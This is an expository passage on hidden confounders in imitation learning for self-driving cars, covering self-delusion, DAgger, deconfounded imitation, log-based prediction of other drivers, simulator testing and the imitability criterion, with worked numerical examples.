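The right update uses only the response. The weights are 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for ice and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for a dry road, so the probability of ice falls to 0.08 / 0.72, or about 11%.

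At the next bend, the controller with the wrong estimate brakes with probability 0.68, which is likely to produce more false evidence. The table shows a run in which the controller keeps braking and the car slows firmly every time.

| Times braked so far | Ice, wrong update | Chance of braking next, wrong update | Ice, right update | Chance of braking next, right update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 23% | 20% | 23% |
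| 1 | 70% | 68% | 11% | 15% |
| 2 | 96% | 91% | 6% | 10% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 95% | 3% | 8% |

Under the wrong update, each act of braking multiplies the odds of ice by 19, while each firm response from the road only halves them, so the road's responses never offset the effect of braking.

Needless braking is a nuisance and may surprise the driver behind, but the mistake that causes it is more dangerous on ice. On an icy road, the controller keeps its speed at the first bend with probability 0.77. Suppose this reveals nothing about the surface. The correct probability of ice is still 20%, but the wrong update treats keeping speed as a driver's choice and cuts it to 1.3%. The controller then has about a 6% chance of braking at the next bend, where human drivers would brake 95% of the time. *Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Vuorio, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) gives the same example in words,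 saying that a self-driving car could infer from its own high speed that there is no ice.

A test on held-out trips would not expose the problem. Informed drivers chose the actions on those trips, so the "wrong" update is correct there, and a network that uses it will predict the drivers' next action better than one that does not.

### Self-delusion in sequence models

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use the term self-delusion for this error, in which a model takes its own actions as evidence about the world. Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model of the expert's behaviour correctly predicts a prize whenever the expert opens a box. If the model chooses instead, with no information about the boxes, it picks one at random. The formula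 for the expert then predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box the model picked, although the true probability is one half.

The model in this example is correct about the expert and the boxes. The mistake is using it to interpret someone else's actions. Self-delusion therefore differs from the biased risk estimates that a confounded log produces, although a controller can suffer from both. It also differs from the copycat problem as researchers usually describe it. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), Ortega and colleagues model the hidden confounder explicitly, while most papers on causal confusion do not, even though a hidden cause could also explain the correlations in those papers.

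Ortega and colleagues then consider a longer task with five slot-machine arms. One arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator that doesn't know which arm is best plays twenty rounds, and either does or doesn't count its own past pulls as evidence about which one it is.

They print three runs of each kind. When the imitator counted its own pulls as evidence, it settled on the best arm in one run and on a wrong arm in the other two. In one of those two, it pulled arm 3 almost every time and won 5 times out of 20. When it used only the payouts, it tried more arms early on and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of all three runs. Three runs can only illustrate the effect, but the probabilities explain it. When the imitator counts pulls as evidence, pulling an arm multiplies its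 odds against any other arm by six, and a failure to pay out divides them by three. Each losing pull therefore doubles the imitator's odds that the arm it pulled is the best one.

Their remedy, counterfactual teaching, involves the expert in training. After the imitator acts, the expert, who knows W, reveals what they would have done, and training adjusts the imitator towards that answer. The history now contains the imitator's own actions, which are not correlated with W in the way the expert's were, so the network learns to use the outcomes instead.

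A fixed log does not allow this. If the imitator keeps speed where the recorded driver braked, the log doesn't show what would have happened next. Another trip in which the driver did keep speed can't supply the answer, because the surface may have been different. Ortega and colleagues stress that more data would not help, even if the log contained every possible sequence of events. In 2021 they described learning from logs alone as an open problem that needs assumptions about the confounder.

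They also say the problem is small when the observations identify W almost immediately, because it then hardly matters whether the controller also treats its own actions as evidence about W. For example, past braking can do little to affect the controller's estimate of the road when a camera shows thick snow, but it can do much more when the hazard is black ice, which is hard to see.

### When a memory of the trip is enough

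Swamy and colleagues prove that, under two main conditions, a learner with a full history can eventually do as well as an expert who perceives W. The history must eventually reveal as much about W as the learner needs, and the expert must be able to recover from the learner's early mistakes with limited loss of performance.

The method of training also matters. Behaviour cloning uses only recorded trips. An older algorithm called DAgger lets the controller drive, collects the expert's choice of action for each situation the controller reached, and retrains it on those choices, much as in counterfactual teaching. Swamy and colleagues bound the learner's average loss per step over a very long trip. For DAgger, the bound is the learner's eventual error multiplied by a measure of how hard it is to recover from a mistake, so early errors do not affect it. For behaviour cloning, the bound is the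 sum of all the learner's errors from the first step onwards.

A walk along a cliff shows that this sum can be the true loss. The learner steps off at step t with probability 1/(t+1), so its error rate shrinks towards zero. Yet the chance that it is still on the cliff after 99 steps is only 1 in 100, and after a fall it receives no reward for the rest of the walk. The example has no hidden variable, so all the harm comes from mistakes that the learner cannot undo.

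A simulated test with five arms and noisy feedback included 100 runs of 2,000 steps for each setting. The learner that ignored its own pulls matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. For the learner that counted its own pulls, a slight change in the noise could determine whether it matched the expert or repeated its first random choice forever, and that choice is right one time in five.

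The second learner did better when the expert made more mistakes. An erratic expert's actions are weaker evidence about W, so the learner is less likely to infer too much about W from its own actions. Vuorio and colleagues likewise found that cloning matched the expert only when the expert's behaviour was noisier than the environment. Careful drivers nearly all slow down on ice, and gentle driving gives only faint signs of the surface, so their behaviour is less noisy than the environment and cloning would not match it.

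Swamy and colleagues also tested two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, with a target speed that the expert knew and the learner did not. HalfCheetah received a signal showing whether it was above or below the target, while Ant received the target itself after 200 steps. Behaviour cloning performed worse with the last five steps of history than with the current state alone. DAgger did not decline sharply with history, and in time it predicted the expert's actions better with history than without.

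The HalfCheetah result is in doubt. Vuorio and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that behaviour cloning did as well as DAgger. They suggest that the original gap may have come from training behaviour cloning on too few demonstrations (25), which is a different problem from self-delusion. The gap returned when they added random errors to the speed signal. This fits the theory, since an unreliable signal makes the expert's actions relatively better evidence. But the results also mean that hiding a variable does not by itself cause self-delusion in practice.

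DAgger is burdensome on the road because a human who knows about the ice would have to say what they would have done in every situation the controller got into. Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't require this feedback and has a similar guarantee in theory, but it needs a simulator in which the controller can practise. Swamy and colleagues note that simulating these trips requires access to W, because W affects what happens next. A driving simulator would therefore need realistic friction, and one fitted to statistics from a confounded log would reproduce their errors.

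### Inferring the condition first and imitating second

Vuorio and colleagues look for a way to do without the expert's answers. Their idea is to separate the two kinds of evidence in the history. One network estimates W from how the world responds, and another learns what drivers do given that estimate. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The controller explores the environment, or a simulation of it, under a policy that has no access to W. Its actions therefore contain no hidden knowledge of W.
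2. An inference model reads each exploratory trip up to a given moment and produces a probability distribution over a set of numbers that stand for W. A second network uses these numbers, the state and the action to predict the next state. Training the two together rewards accurate prediction, so the numbers come to describe whatever affects the outcome. For a car, this might be how strongly the brakes work.
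3. The researchers apply the inference model to the expert's recorded trips. This is legitimate because the physics is the same whoever drives. Each trip now has an estimate of its W.
4. Behaviour cloning trains a policy on the recorded actions, with both the state and the estimated W as inputs.

In deployment, the controller alternates between updating its estimate of W and acting as the expert would under that estimate. At first, the estimate is a guess. As the controller observes how the car responds to its actions, the estimate should approach the true value and the controller should behave more like the expert.

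The first step can use the policy still in training, so it needs no separate exploration program. But the unfinished controller then has to act without knowing the hidden condition, which is much easier to allow in a simulator than on an icy road.

Step 3 works only if the recorded trips contain outcomes that reveal W. If drivers go so gently on ice that the car responds exactly as it would on a dry road, the inference model cannot distinguish the icy trips from the dry ones. The careful driving that makes the log misleading could then also remove the evidence needed to correct it.

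Vuorio and colleagues prove that recorded trips alone can be enough, but only if each trip contains every state and action infinitely often. They say that long, noisy demonstrations that cover the possibilities well might be enough in practice. In a driving log, the same driver on the same icy trip would have to brake sometimes and keep speed at other times in every relevant situation. Their algorithm for this case learns the physics from the log and uses it to generate artificial trips for training the inference model. When neither the log nor exploration covers enough of the possibilities, the learner has to question the expert, as in DAgger.

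Their experiments use the version with exploration. They began with Ortega and colleagues' five-armed bandit, but ran it for 100 rounds instead of twenty and repeated each method ten times. An ordinary clone with a memory closely followed the calculation that counts its own pulls as evidence. It did well on the expert's recorded trips, but much worse than the expert when it made its own choices. The new method closely followed the correct calculation in both situations.

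They then used three simulated control tasks. In a lunar lander task, a hidden setting swapped the left and right engines, and the simulator sometimes replaced the controller's action with a random one. HalfCheetah again had a hidden target speed, and Ant had a hidden place to run to, with only noisy hints about each. The experts were programs that generated unlimited demonstrations, so a shortage of data could not explain any failure.

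The ordinary clone did much worse than a clone that received W as an input. DAgger came close to the informed clone in all three tasks. The new method clearly beat the ordinary clone, matched DAgger in two tasks and came close in the third. It had the most trouble with Ant, because the controller cannot tell from one noisy hint which way to run and could set off in the wrong direction. DAgger's expert could teach a controller how to recover from that mistake.

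Vuorio and colleagues also tested GAIL, a form of inverse reinforcement learning that should handle hidden variables in theory. It did better than the ordinary clone on the lander but worse on HalfCheetah and Ant. They conclude that such methods are hard to get working in practice.

None of these tasks involves driving, and W stays fixed throughout each attempt. Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge that W may not stay fixed in driving, where a hidden condition might apply to one short stretch of road and not the next.

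### Recent tests of history in driving models

Tests on driving models from 2025 and 2026 show that using history can do harm, but they do not isolate hidden confounders. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined Alpamayo-1.5, a model that takes camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning and then plans a trajectory. They removed one input at a time on 120 recorded clips. Removing the recent motion changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, and about 12 times as much on a second set of 120 clips showing unusual events, such as roadworks. The cameras had much more relative influence on planned sideways movement.

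They also let the model drive in simulated reconstructions of real scenes. In 24 scenes where avoiding a stopped car required braking, the model drove about 2 metres per second slower than in a run where that car kept moving, but it still hit the car in 13 of them. In separate simulated scenes, a simple classifier could detect an obstacle almost perfectly from the network's internal representation of the images, so the obstacle was not a hidden variable. When the researchers added a penalty for hitting the obstacle to the trajectory generator, without retraining the model, the collisions in the 24 scenes disappeared. The model could therefore brake, but its recent speed influenced the plan too much.

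Zhou and colleagues' benchmark keeps a car's first second of motion and changes its goal, which comes closer to testing a hidden destination. Their imitation planner reached the goal in 51% of the original scenes but only 21% of those with altered goals. Zhou and colleagues recognise that this comparison is unfair to the planner, because the planner follows its most probable trajectory without regard to the goal. When they picked whichever of its six trajectories ended nearest the goal, it succeeded in 31%.

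Adding reinforcement learning raised the figure to 50%, but collisions rose from 16% to 22% and departures from the road from 9% to 27%. The combined planner also received the goal as an input, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from relying less on history.

Other results suggest that the content of the history matters more than its length. *PADriver* (2025) reports that a driving program built on a multimodal language model tended to repeat its earlier behaviour when its input included past actions. The program did significantly better when given the car's coordinates or speed instead. This looks like the distinction between actions and outcomes, though the two are not fully separate here, because a car's speed is largely the result of its earlier actions.

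*Not All History Helps* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied a planner that keeps its earlier plans in memory. These plans can become outdated when the car brakes, stops or sets off again. On nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, keeping one earlier planning step gave smaller trajectory errors and fewer predicted collisions than keeping two or four. But *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) found that three past frames gave its planner the best balance of performance and efficiency. The two planners store and use history differently, so these results don't establish a correct length. Comparisons with recorded drives can't fully test for self-delusion, since it appears when the controller's own actions affect what happens next.

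### When the evidence comes too late

Even a controller that calculates perfectly needs evidence to infer the hidden condition. The earlier road is slick half the time, and keeping speed is always safe when it is dry but only 10% of the time when it is slick. Suppose the surface now stays the same for the whole trip. If the controller keeps speed once and nothing goes wrong, the probability that the road is slick falls from 50% to 9%. This information is valuable, but the controller ran a 45% risk of failure to get it. If it slows down and stays safe, the probability only rises from 50% to 53%, because slowing down is nearly as safe on one surface as on the other.

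The guarantees for learning from history do not cover the harm from mistakes a controller makes while it is still guessing at W. Swamy and colleagues' results concern average performance over an unlimited trip and require mistakes to be recoverable. Vuorio and colleagues raise a similar problem with a robot that, while still guessing, pushes an object out of its reach, after which no expert behaviour can complete the task. They suggest resetting the environment and trying again, which is possible in a simulator but not after a crash.

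Sometimes a controller can get the information with less risk, for example by braking gently on an empty stretch before a bend. It may not learn to do this from the log, because a driver who has heard the weather forecast has less need to test the brakes. Vuorio and colleagues note that discovering W most quickly may require behaviour the expert never demonstrated, so an engineer might have to add the test.

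Gentle braking before a bend cannot reveal a patch of black ice that begins in the middle of the bend. Unless another car or a roadside cue indicates the ice, the controller has no evidence of it until the car skids.

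## How the same error enters models of other drivers

A controller has to predict what the drivers around it will do, and engineers usually fit the prediction models to the same kind of driving log. A confounder missing from the log can distort the forecast of another car's behaviour. In Etesami and Geiger's example, a driver in the slower lane signals and then moves out, and a driver coming up behind in the faster lane sees the signal and slows. A drone overhead records both cars' movements but not the indicator light.

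### The missing indicator light

To keep the example simple, Etesami and Geiger assume that the car behind slows and the car ahead changes lane whenever the light is on, and that neither happens when it is off. In the log, the car ahead therefore changes lane every time the car behind slows, and never when it speeds up. Someone who mistook this pattern for cause and effect would conclude that if a controller makes the car behind accelerate, the car ahead will stay in its lane. But the driver ahead had decided to change lane before the car behind responded, and might still do so if it accelerates.

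Real drivers are less consistent, so suppose the car ahead signals in 200 of 1,000 otherwise identical moments. In those 200, the driver behind slows 180 times and speeds up 20 times. The car ahead then moves out in 95% of the cases where the driver behind slows, but in only 60% of those where the driver behind speeds up, because some drivers wait for a bigger gap. In the 800 moments without a signal, the driver behind slows 80 times and speeds up 720 times, and the car ahead never moves out.

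The log then has 740 cases of speeding up, 12 of them with a lane change (1.6%), and 260 cases of slowing, 171 of them with a lane change (66%). For a controller that cannot observe the light, the true rates are 0.2 × 0.60 = 12% if it speeds up and 0.2 × 0.95 = 19% if it slows. Slowing therefore raises the chance of a lane change by 7 percentage points, while the rates in the log differ by 64. A planner using the log's rates would estimate the chance of a car moving into its path when it speeds up at about 1 in 60, when the true chance is about 1 in 8.

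Even a controller that could detect the light would not learn the 60% figure from this log.

### Working back from the recording to the true state

Etesami and Geiger's remedy relies on knowing how the recording equipment distorts what it records. Let W be the true state, such as whether the light is on, and X the imperfect recording of it. Tests of the sensor, or physical knowledge about it, supply P(X | W), the probability of each reading in each true state. If the reading depends only on the true state, then for every action and outcome

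P(X, A, X') = Σ_W P(X | W) · P(W, A, X')

The log gives the left-hand side. The unknowns are the probabilities P(W, A, X'), and there is one linear equation for each value the recording can take.

Suppose the drone has a poor camera that registers a lit indicator 90% of the time and mistakes an unlit one for a lit one 20% of the time. Let p be the probability that the light is on, the car behind speeds up and the car ahead moves out, and let q be the same probability with the light off. With the numbers above, the log would give

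0.9p + 0.2q = 0.0108

0.1p + 0.8q = 0.0012

The solution is p = 0.012 and q = 0, so every such lane change happened with the light on. The same calculation for speeding up without a lane change gives 0.008 with the light on. Dividing 0.012 by the total of 0.020 recovers the true rate of 60%. Treating the camera's readings as correct would have given 6.7%, because nearly nine in ten of the "lit" readings among cars that sped up are false alarms.

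The equations have a single solution when the recording has as many possible values as the true state and the matrix of sensor probabilities can be inverted. If the recording has fewer possible values, many solutions fit. If the drone cannot detect the light at all, only one equation remains, p + q = 0.012, and p can be anything from 0 to 0.012. Cases without a lane change are just as undetermined, so the rate of moving out with the light on could be anything from 0 to 100%.

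For such cases, Etesami and Geiger give an algorithm that finds the corners of the solution set. It uses a singular-value decomposition, a standard way to handle matrices that cannot be inverted, and then searches for the corner points where no probability is negative. Every other solution is a weighted average of those corners. Extra knowledge can narrow the set enough to give a useful bound.

Speeds and distances are continuous, so they need a different method. Etesami and Geiger solve the case where all relationships are linear and the recording is an invertible mixture of the true quantities plus noise of known size. They subtract the known noise from the variation in the recorded data before estimating how the outcome depends on the action and the state. Without this correction, the estimated effect of the action would include some of the effect of the badly measured state. With unlimited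 data, the method gives the exact answer.

They also offer a cruder approximation that works without linearity:

P̃(X' | W, A) = Σ_X P(X | W) · P(X' | X, A)

This averages the logged rate for each reading over the readings that the true state would produce. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) from the correct answer is at most I(W; X' | A, X), the information that the true state W still carries about the outcome X' once the action A and the recording X are known. This information is zero if the recording reveals the true state completely.

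The bound applies to an average over the states and actions in the log, so the approximation can be good overall and still be badly wrong in the rare case that causes collisions. In the example with the poor camera, the approximation puts the rate of moving out at 6.0% when the light is on and the car behind speeds up, which is a tenth of the true rate. This combination makes up only 2% of the log, so it adds little to the average error.

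Etesami and Geiger derive these action effects for a controller that sees the full state. For a controller that cannot see the light, averaging the recovered rates gives the 12% above.

### Tests on highway data and in simulation

To test the linear method, Etesami and Geiger used pairs of cars from highD that were in the same lane, less than 50 metres apart and travelling at 80 km/h or more. They estimated how the front car's acceleration affects the follower's acceleration 1.5 seconds later. They treated the recorded distance, speeds and follower's acceleration as the true state, then produced a degraded recording by multiplying these quantities by a random matrix and adding noise. They trained on up to 20,000 samples and measured the squared error on 1,000 test samples, averaged over 20 repetitions. With enough data, the exact method was more accurate than the average-based approximation,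 although its estimates varied more.

The experiment used real trajectories from highD with an artificial sensor fault. Etesami and Geiger left out indicator lights because highD doesn't record them, so they couldn't have checked the results. The experiment therefore supports the mathematics of correcting a known sensor fault, but it doesn't show that the method can recover a cue the drone missed entirely.

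The simulated experiment does include the indicator. The demonstrator sees the other car's indicator and its speed, which ranges from 40 to 60 km/h in steps of 5. The demonstrator slows by 5 km/h when the light is on, and otherwise keeps its speed or speeds up by 5 km/h. The imitator's training data contain only a noisy measurement of the demonstrator's own speed, but the imitator has the demonstrator's sensors when it drives. In principle, its best policy is therefore the demonstrator's, and the same kind of linear equations constrain what that policy can be.

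The equations left several policies possible, so Etesami and Geiger added a criterion that restricts how the imitator may respond to the light, and solved the resulting problem as a linear program. They compared the learned policies with the true one at three combinations of action, speed and light, for different sample sizes. Because the criterion builds in some knowledge of how to respond to an indicator, the experiment does not show that an imitator could learn this from the speed data alone.

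### Predicting a response to a planned path

A planner usually compares several paths before choosing one, and other drivers may respond differently to each. Benchmarks mostly test forecasts that ignore the planned path, according to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025). A conditional predictor instead takes the path as an input. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) reports that giving a predictor one car's actual future path cut its weighted error for another car by about 10%, from 3.49 to 3.14.

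Some of that gain may come from information the other driver did not have. *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) gives the example of a robot car that plans to force its way into a roundabout. Recorded drivers who entered fast often did so because the other car had already begun to yield. A model that predicts the other driver's response given the whole entry therefore learns mainly from occasions when the other driver gave way. In the example, it predicts yielding with probability 1.0, but the true probability is 0.7.

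Conditioning in this way treats the other driver as if they knew the plan in advance. To predict what happens when the robot car carries out its plan regardless, the model has to treat the plan as an intervention, do(A). If A_t is the controller's action at step t and B_t is the other car's state, then

P(B_1, …, B_T | X, do(A_1, …, A_T)) = Π_t P(B_t | X, B_1, …, B_{t−1}, A_1, …, A_{t−1})

Each prediction on the right uses only what has already happened.

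Tang and colleagues compared the two predictions in a simulation of two cars heading for the same point, both 15 metres away. The human-driven car started at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5. The robot car then accelerated hard to 10 metres per second, although it would normally have yielded. In the conditional prediction, the human always gave way and the cars never collided. When the researchers simulated the manoeuvre itself, the human sometimes did not give way, and otherwise began to brake much later than predicted.

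The roundabout problem differs from the missing indicator because the log can contain everything needed to solve it. Given complete data, a model that doesn't use future actions would predict the human's response correctly. The same model would still get the indicator case wrong, because the light comes on before either car moves and is a hidden common cause of what both cars do. The lane-change rate after the car behind speeds up is still 1.6% in the log, and the formula would use that rate.

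Tang and colleagues also looked for this use of the future in Trajectron++, a published prediction model, on the nuScenes recordings. They divided the robot car's six-second future path into three parts and measured how much each part improved the model's forecast of other road users over the first two seconds. The last four seconds should have contributed nothing, but they accounted for about 40% of the improvement in predicted position at the two-second mark. When the researchers blocked one faulty input channel, the average contribution of those four seconds fell to zero.

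The amounts were small, at 0.0226 out of 0.0558 on the study's distance measure, and varied greatly between cases. Yet they could change which model seems better. Compared with a model that had no access to the path, the original improved a likelihood-based score by 13.4% and the corrected version by only 4.8%. Their best-of-six distance errors were almost the same. Tang and colleagues did not use either model to drive, so they did not measure the effect on collisions.

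*MotionLM* (2023) found a similar pattern on Waymo's data. The average distance error was 0.590 when the model could use another car's entire future, and 0.600 when it could use only the part that had already happened by each predicted moment. *MotionLM* warns against using the more accurate version to judge whether a plan is safe. When one car follows another, the front car's braking usually causes the follower's, but a model that conditions on the whole future can use the follower's braking to predict the front car's.

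One way to avoid the problem is to use a model that generates everyone's movements step by step, with the controller's steps fixed to its plan. *INTERACT* (2026) does this with an existing traffic model, SMART, without retraining it. The method keeps events in the right order, but the quality of each predicted step still depends on the log SMART learned from.

### Simulated drivers who know too much

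Learned traffic simulators can make the same mistake. A test engineer might tell one simulated car to cut in late, to test how the car behind responds. *CaFe* (Tung, Phoolari and colleagues, 2026) found that other simulated cars could respond to that instruction before the cut-in began, which can prevent the conflict the engineer wanted to create.

The researchers measured this by running each scene twice with the same random numbers. In the second run, they removed all instructions but made the instructed cars repeat their exact movements from the first. The other cars had the same movements to respond to in both runs, so any difference in their behaviour came from leaked instructions. They counted the nearby moving road users that ended up more than half a metre from where they were in the other run.

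| Simulator | Road users affected after 8 seconds | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions shared with every car | 82.7% | 0.7651 |
| Private instructions, but access to other cars' planned movements | 26.7% | 0.7628 |
| ECoSim, a published simulator | 22.6% | 0.7685 |
| CaFe, with access only to predictions based on executed movements | 0% | 0.7631 |

The realism score, which compares simulated traffic with recorded traffic, is nearly the same for a simulator that leaks intentions as for one that does not. The leak's practical effect is less clear. In a separate test of 500 pairs of cars, the uninstructed car collided with the instructed one in 5.3% of runs when it had access to planned movements and in 5.8% with CaFe, a difference that could be due to chance.

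A private instruction resembles a hidden variable because only one driver knows it. But Tung and colleagues could remove the instruction and run the scene again, which nobody can do with an indicator light in an old recording. Their test also cannot detect errors that a simulator learned because the light was missing from its data. A simulated car could wrongly treat the other car's acceleration as a reason to stay in its lane and still pass the test, because that response depends only on visible movement.

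### What log replay and reactive traffic can test

The simplest way to test a planner in simulation is to replay the recorded traffic around it. nuPlan offers this, and *Towards learning-based planning* describes a second option in which other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for keeping distance from the car ahead. IDM vehicles start at their recorded positions and speeds, then follow the centre of their lane. Pedestrians and cyclists do not react in either case, because the nuPlan team considered their behaviour too hard to model.

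These methods would give very different results on the indicator example. The learned agent in the table receives only the cars' positions and speeds, and it reproduces the log perfectly.

| How the car ahead moves | It changes lane when the controller speeds up | It changes lane when the controller slows |
|---|---|---|
| True response | 12% | 19% |
| Learned reactive agent | 1.6% | 66% |
| Log replay | 18% | 18% |
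| IDM vehicle | 0% | 0% |

Log replay does surprisingly well here. The car ahead moves out when it did in the recording, whatever the controller does, so the original follower's choice cannot bias the result. Replay overstates the danger of speeding up only because a replayed driver cannot decide to wait. The learned agent does react to the controller, but it learned how to react from confounded data. Its error would be smaller if cars usually drifted towards the lane marking before moving out, because the drift would partly reveal what the light had signalled.

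Replay is less useful when a condition affects the controlled car itself. A recording made on ice contains other people's cautious driving, but the simulator has to calculate how the controlled car brakes. If it assumes the same grip in every scene, the other cars still drive cautiously while the controlled car brakes as if there were no ice. The test will not reveal that the planner brakes too late.

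Reactive traffic changes planners' scores considerably. In *nuPlan-R* (2025), the recorded human drive scored 75.86 among Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) vehicles and 94.25 among learned agents on a random set of scenes. IDM vehicles don't closely match the original traffic, so a path that was safe when recorded can become unsafe among them. The higher score is evidence that the learned agents behave realistically around a car that drives as the human did, but not that they respond realistically to actions humans avoided, where a confounded log is least reliable.

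*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) also warns that rule-based traffic can hide planners' weaknesses and distort their rankings, partly because IDM vehicles cannot react to cars in adjacent lanes. Replacing them with learned agents addresses that limitation but may import errors from the log. Running a planner against both replayed and learned traffic would at least show where its safety depends on other drivers making room.

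Some engineers now use world models, programs that generate future scenes or video for a chosen action. *BirdDreams* (2026) generates vehicles that react to the controlled car, and people judged their behaviour more realistic than that of an earlier model. But people watching a plausible lane change cannot tell whether it happens in 2% or 12% of such situations. World models can also underestimate risk because routine driving includes few crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) addresses this by adding videos of real accidents. A hidden confounder can make a risky action look safe too, but adding crash videos would not show which drivers had seen an indicator.

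A recording can also help answer the narrower question of what would have happened on that occasion. If the car ahead moved out in the recording, its light must have been on, so the chance that it would also have moved out in front of an accelerating car is 60%, not 12%. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) argues that a model has to use such evidence from the recorded outcome before it changes the action. In a simulation where the correct futures were known, two existing world models that predicted directly from the new action did not match them. A simple method that carried over the evidence from the recording came much closer. The study covered only short periods in which the new action did not affect other road users.

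### Closed-loop failures with other causes

An open-loop test compares a planner's output with a recording, while a closed-loop test lets the planner drive, so its actions affect what happens next. Hidden confounding could cause a planner to score high on the first test and low on the second, but so could many other faults. The open-loop score can't be used to identify the cause, because it rewards agreement with drivers who were responding to a light missing from the data.

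*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined why planners fail to turn at junctions. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from logged scenes, four planners turned successfully in 86–95% of cases. When the same planners drove by themselves in simulated reconstructions of real roads, they passed between 9% and 68% of cases, depending on the planner and the simulator. At-fault collisions with other vehicles made up only about a tenth of the failures.

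Gao and colleagues then rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to a junction. When the rotation was towards the planner's weaker side, the car failed between a fifth and a third of the turns it had previously passed. With the planned heading corrected, it passed about half of the failed turns they tested. These results point to small steering errors that the planner does not correct, and can be explained without a missing cue.

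Other studies find different causes. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) trained two planners on artificial emergencies because ordinary driving logs contain few real ones. One planner's collision rate in an independent closed-loop test fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. The other improved a great deal in open-loop tests but only modestly in closed-loop tests. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left a planner unchanged and added a program that adjusted and checked its paths. Collisions over 220 simulated routes fell from 117 to 97, so some of the original failures were avoidable without retraining the planner or giving it a missing cue.

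Prediction models can also misuse information that is in the log. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had people label which road users influenced the driver in Waymo's scenes, then deleted road users who had not. The tested models' prediction error changed by 25–38%, although the deletions should have made no difference.

*CaRL* (2025) reports that imitation planners score 85–90 in replayed nuPlan traffic but have difficulty with IDM traffic, and attributes this to their having been trained in non-reactive traffic. Like the other closed-loop results, this comparison does not isolate the effect of a hidden confounder.

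Researchers could use a simulator to measure the harm done by the confounding. *BranchDrive* (2026) starts from one simulated situation, applies several different actions and records what follows each, although the paper does not claim that its results are exact causal effects on real roads. Researchers could add an indicator light to such a simulator and create two logs, one from drivers who respond to the light and one from drivers who slow equally often but at random. They could then train the same planner on each log, leaving the light out of the data both times. Any consistent difference in how safely the two versions drove would measure the harm.

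## When a driver can still be imitated safely

A planner that compares the risks of different actions needs the deployment statistics, which may not be recoverable from a confounded log. A controller that copies drivers can be built without knowing how dangerous each action is, provided it has the same kinds of accidents as the drivers, equally often. A clone can achieve this for some causal diagrams, depending on what the hidden variable influences.

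Zhang and colleagues make this precise with the idea of imitability. Let Y be the outcome that matters, such as whether the car collides. The log does not need to record it. The drivers' performance is imitable if an engineer can compute, from the log and the diagram, a policy π that uses only recorded inputs and satisfies

P(Y | do(π)) = P(Y)

in every world that fits the diagram. The left side is how often each outcome occurs when the policy drives, and the right side is how often it occurred when the drivers did. The words "every world" make this demanding, because a diagram leaves open how strong each influence is and in what direction it works.

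Imitability differs from identifiability, which is whether we can compute a policy's performance from the log. If the log omits Y, we can't compute it, but a clone may still be certain to match the drivers. Zhang and colleagues give a case of the reverse, where we can compute the effect of every action from the log, but no policy that lacks the hidden variable can do as well as a driver who perceives it.

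### A perfect driver and a clone that scores 0.5

Their main example is the drone recording that omits the tail light of the car ahead. In the numerical version, the recorded state X, the tail light W, the action A and the outcome Y are each 0 or 1. The light is on half the time, whatever the recorded state. The driver chooses A = 1 when X and W are equal and A = 0 when they differ. Y is 1 whenever the action follows this rule and 0 otherwise, so the driver's average outcome is 1.

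In the log, both actions appear equally often in each recorded state. A clone that matches P(A | X) exactly therefore chooses at random and is right half the time, for an average score of 0.5. No other rule based on X would do better, because X contains no information about the light.

The numbers are artificial, and real tail lights are easier to guess from the traffic. But the example shows that neither a flawless driver nor a flawless copy guarantees a good result.

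### A test for the inputs

Zhang and colleagues provide a test, the π-backdoor criterion, for whether a single action is imitable. It starts by deleting every arrow that leaves the action in the causal diagram. Any remaining connection between the action and the outcome must then come from something other than the action's own effects. The test looks for a set Z of recorded inputs, all available before the action, such that

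Y ⊥ A | Z, in the diagram without the arrows out of A

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Once Z is known, the driver's choice must carry no information about the outcome beyond the action's own effect. If such a set exists, the right policy clones the driver from those inputs alone, with π(A | Z) = P(A | Z). Otherwise, the performance is not imitable.

To see why passing is sufficient, compare the outcome under the driver with the outcome under the policy:

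P(Y) = Σ_Z Σ_A P(Z) · P(A | Z) · P(Y | Z, A)

P(Y | do(π)) = Σ_Z Σ_A P(Z) · π(A | Z) · P(Y | Z, do(A))

The first factor is the same in both lines because Z comes before the action. Cloning makes the second factors equal, and the criterion makes the third factors equal.

Zhang and colleagues prove that passing is also necessary by constructing a world in which imitation fails. When no set passes, a chain of hidden common causes connects the action to the outcome, and no choice of recorded inputs breaks it. They make each hidden cause a fair coin, 0 or 1, and let each remaining variable on the chain show whether an odd or even number of its causes equal 1. Each coin then reaches the outcome by two routes and cancels itself out, so the driver always gets the perfect result. When an imitator chooses the action, one of the routes disappears and a coin is left uncancelled. The recorded inputs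 give no clue to that coin's value, so the outcome is 50–50 under every policy. The tail-light example is a short chain of this kind.

Failing the test therefore means no policy comes with a guarantee. The loss on a real road could be much smaller than in the constructed world, or zero.

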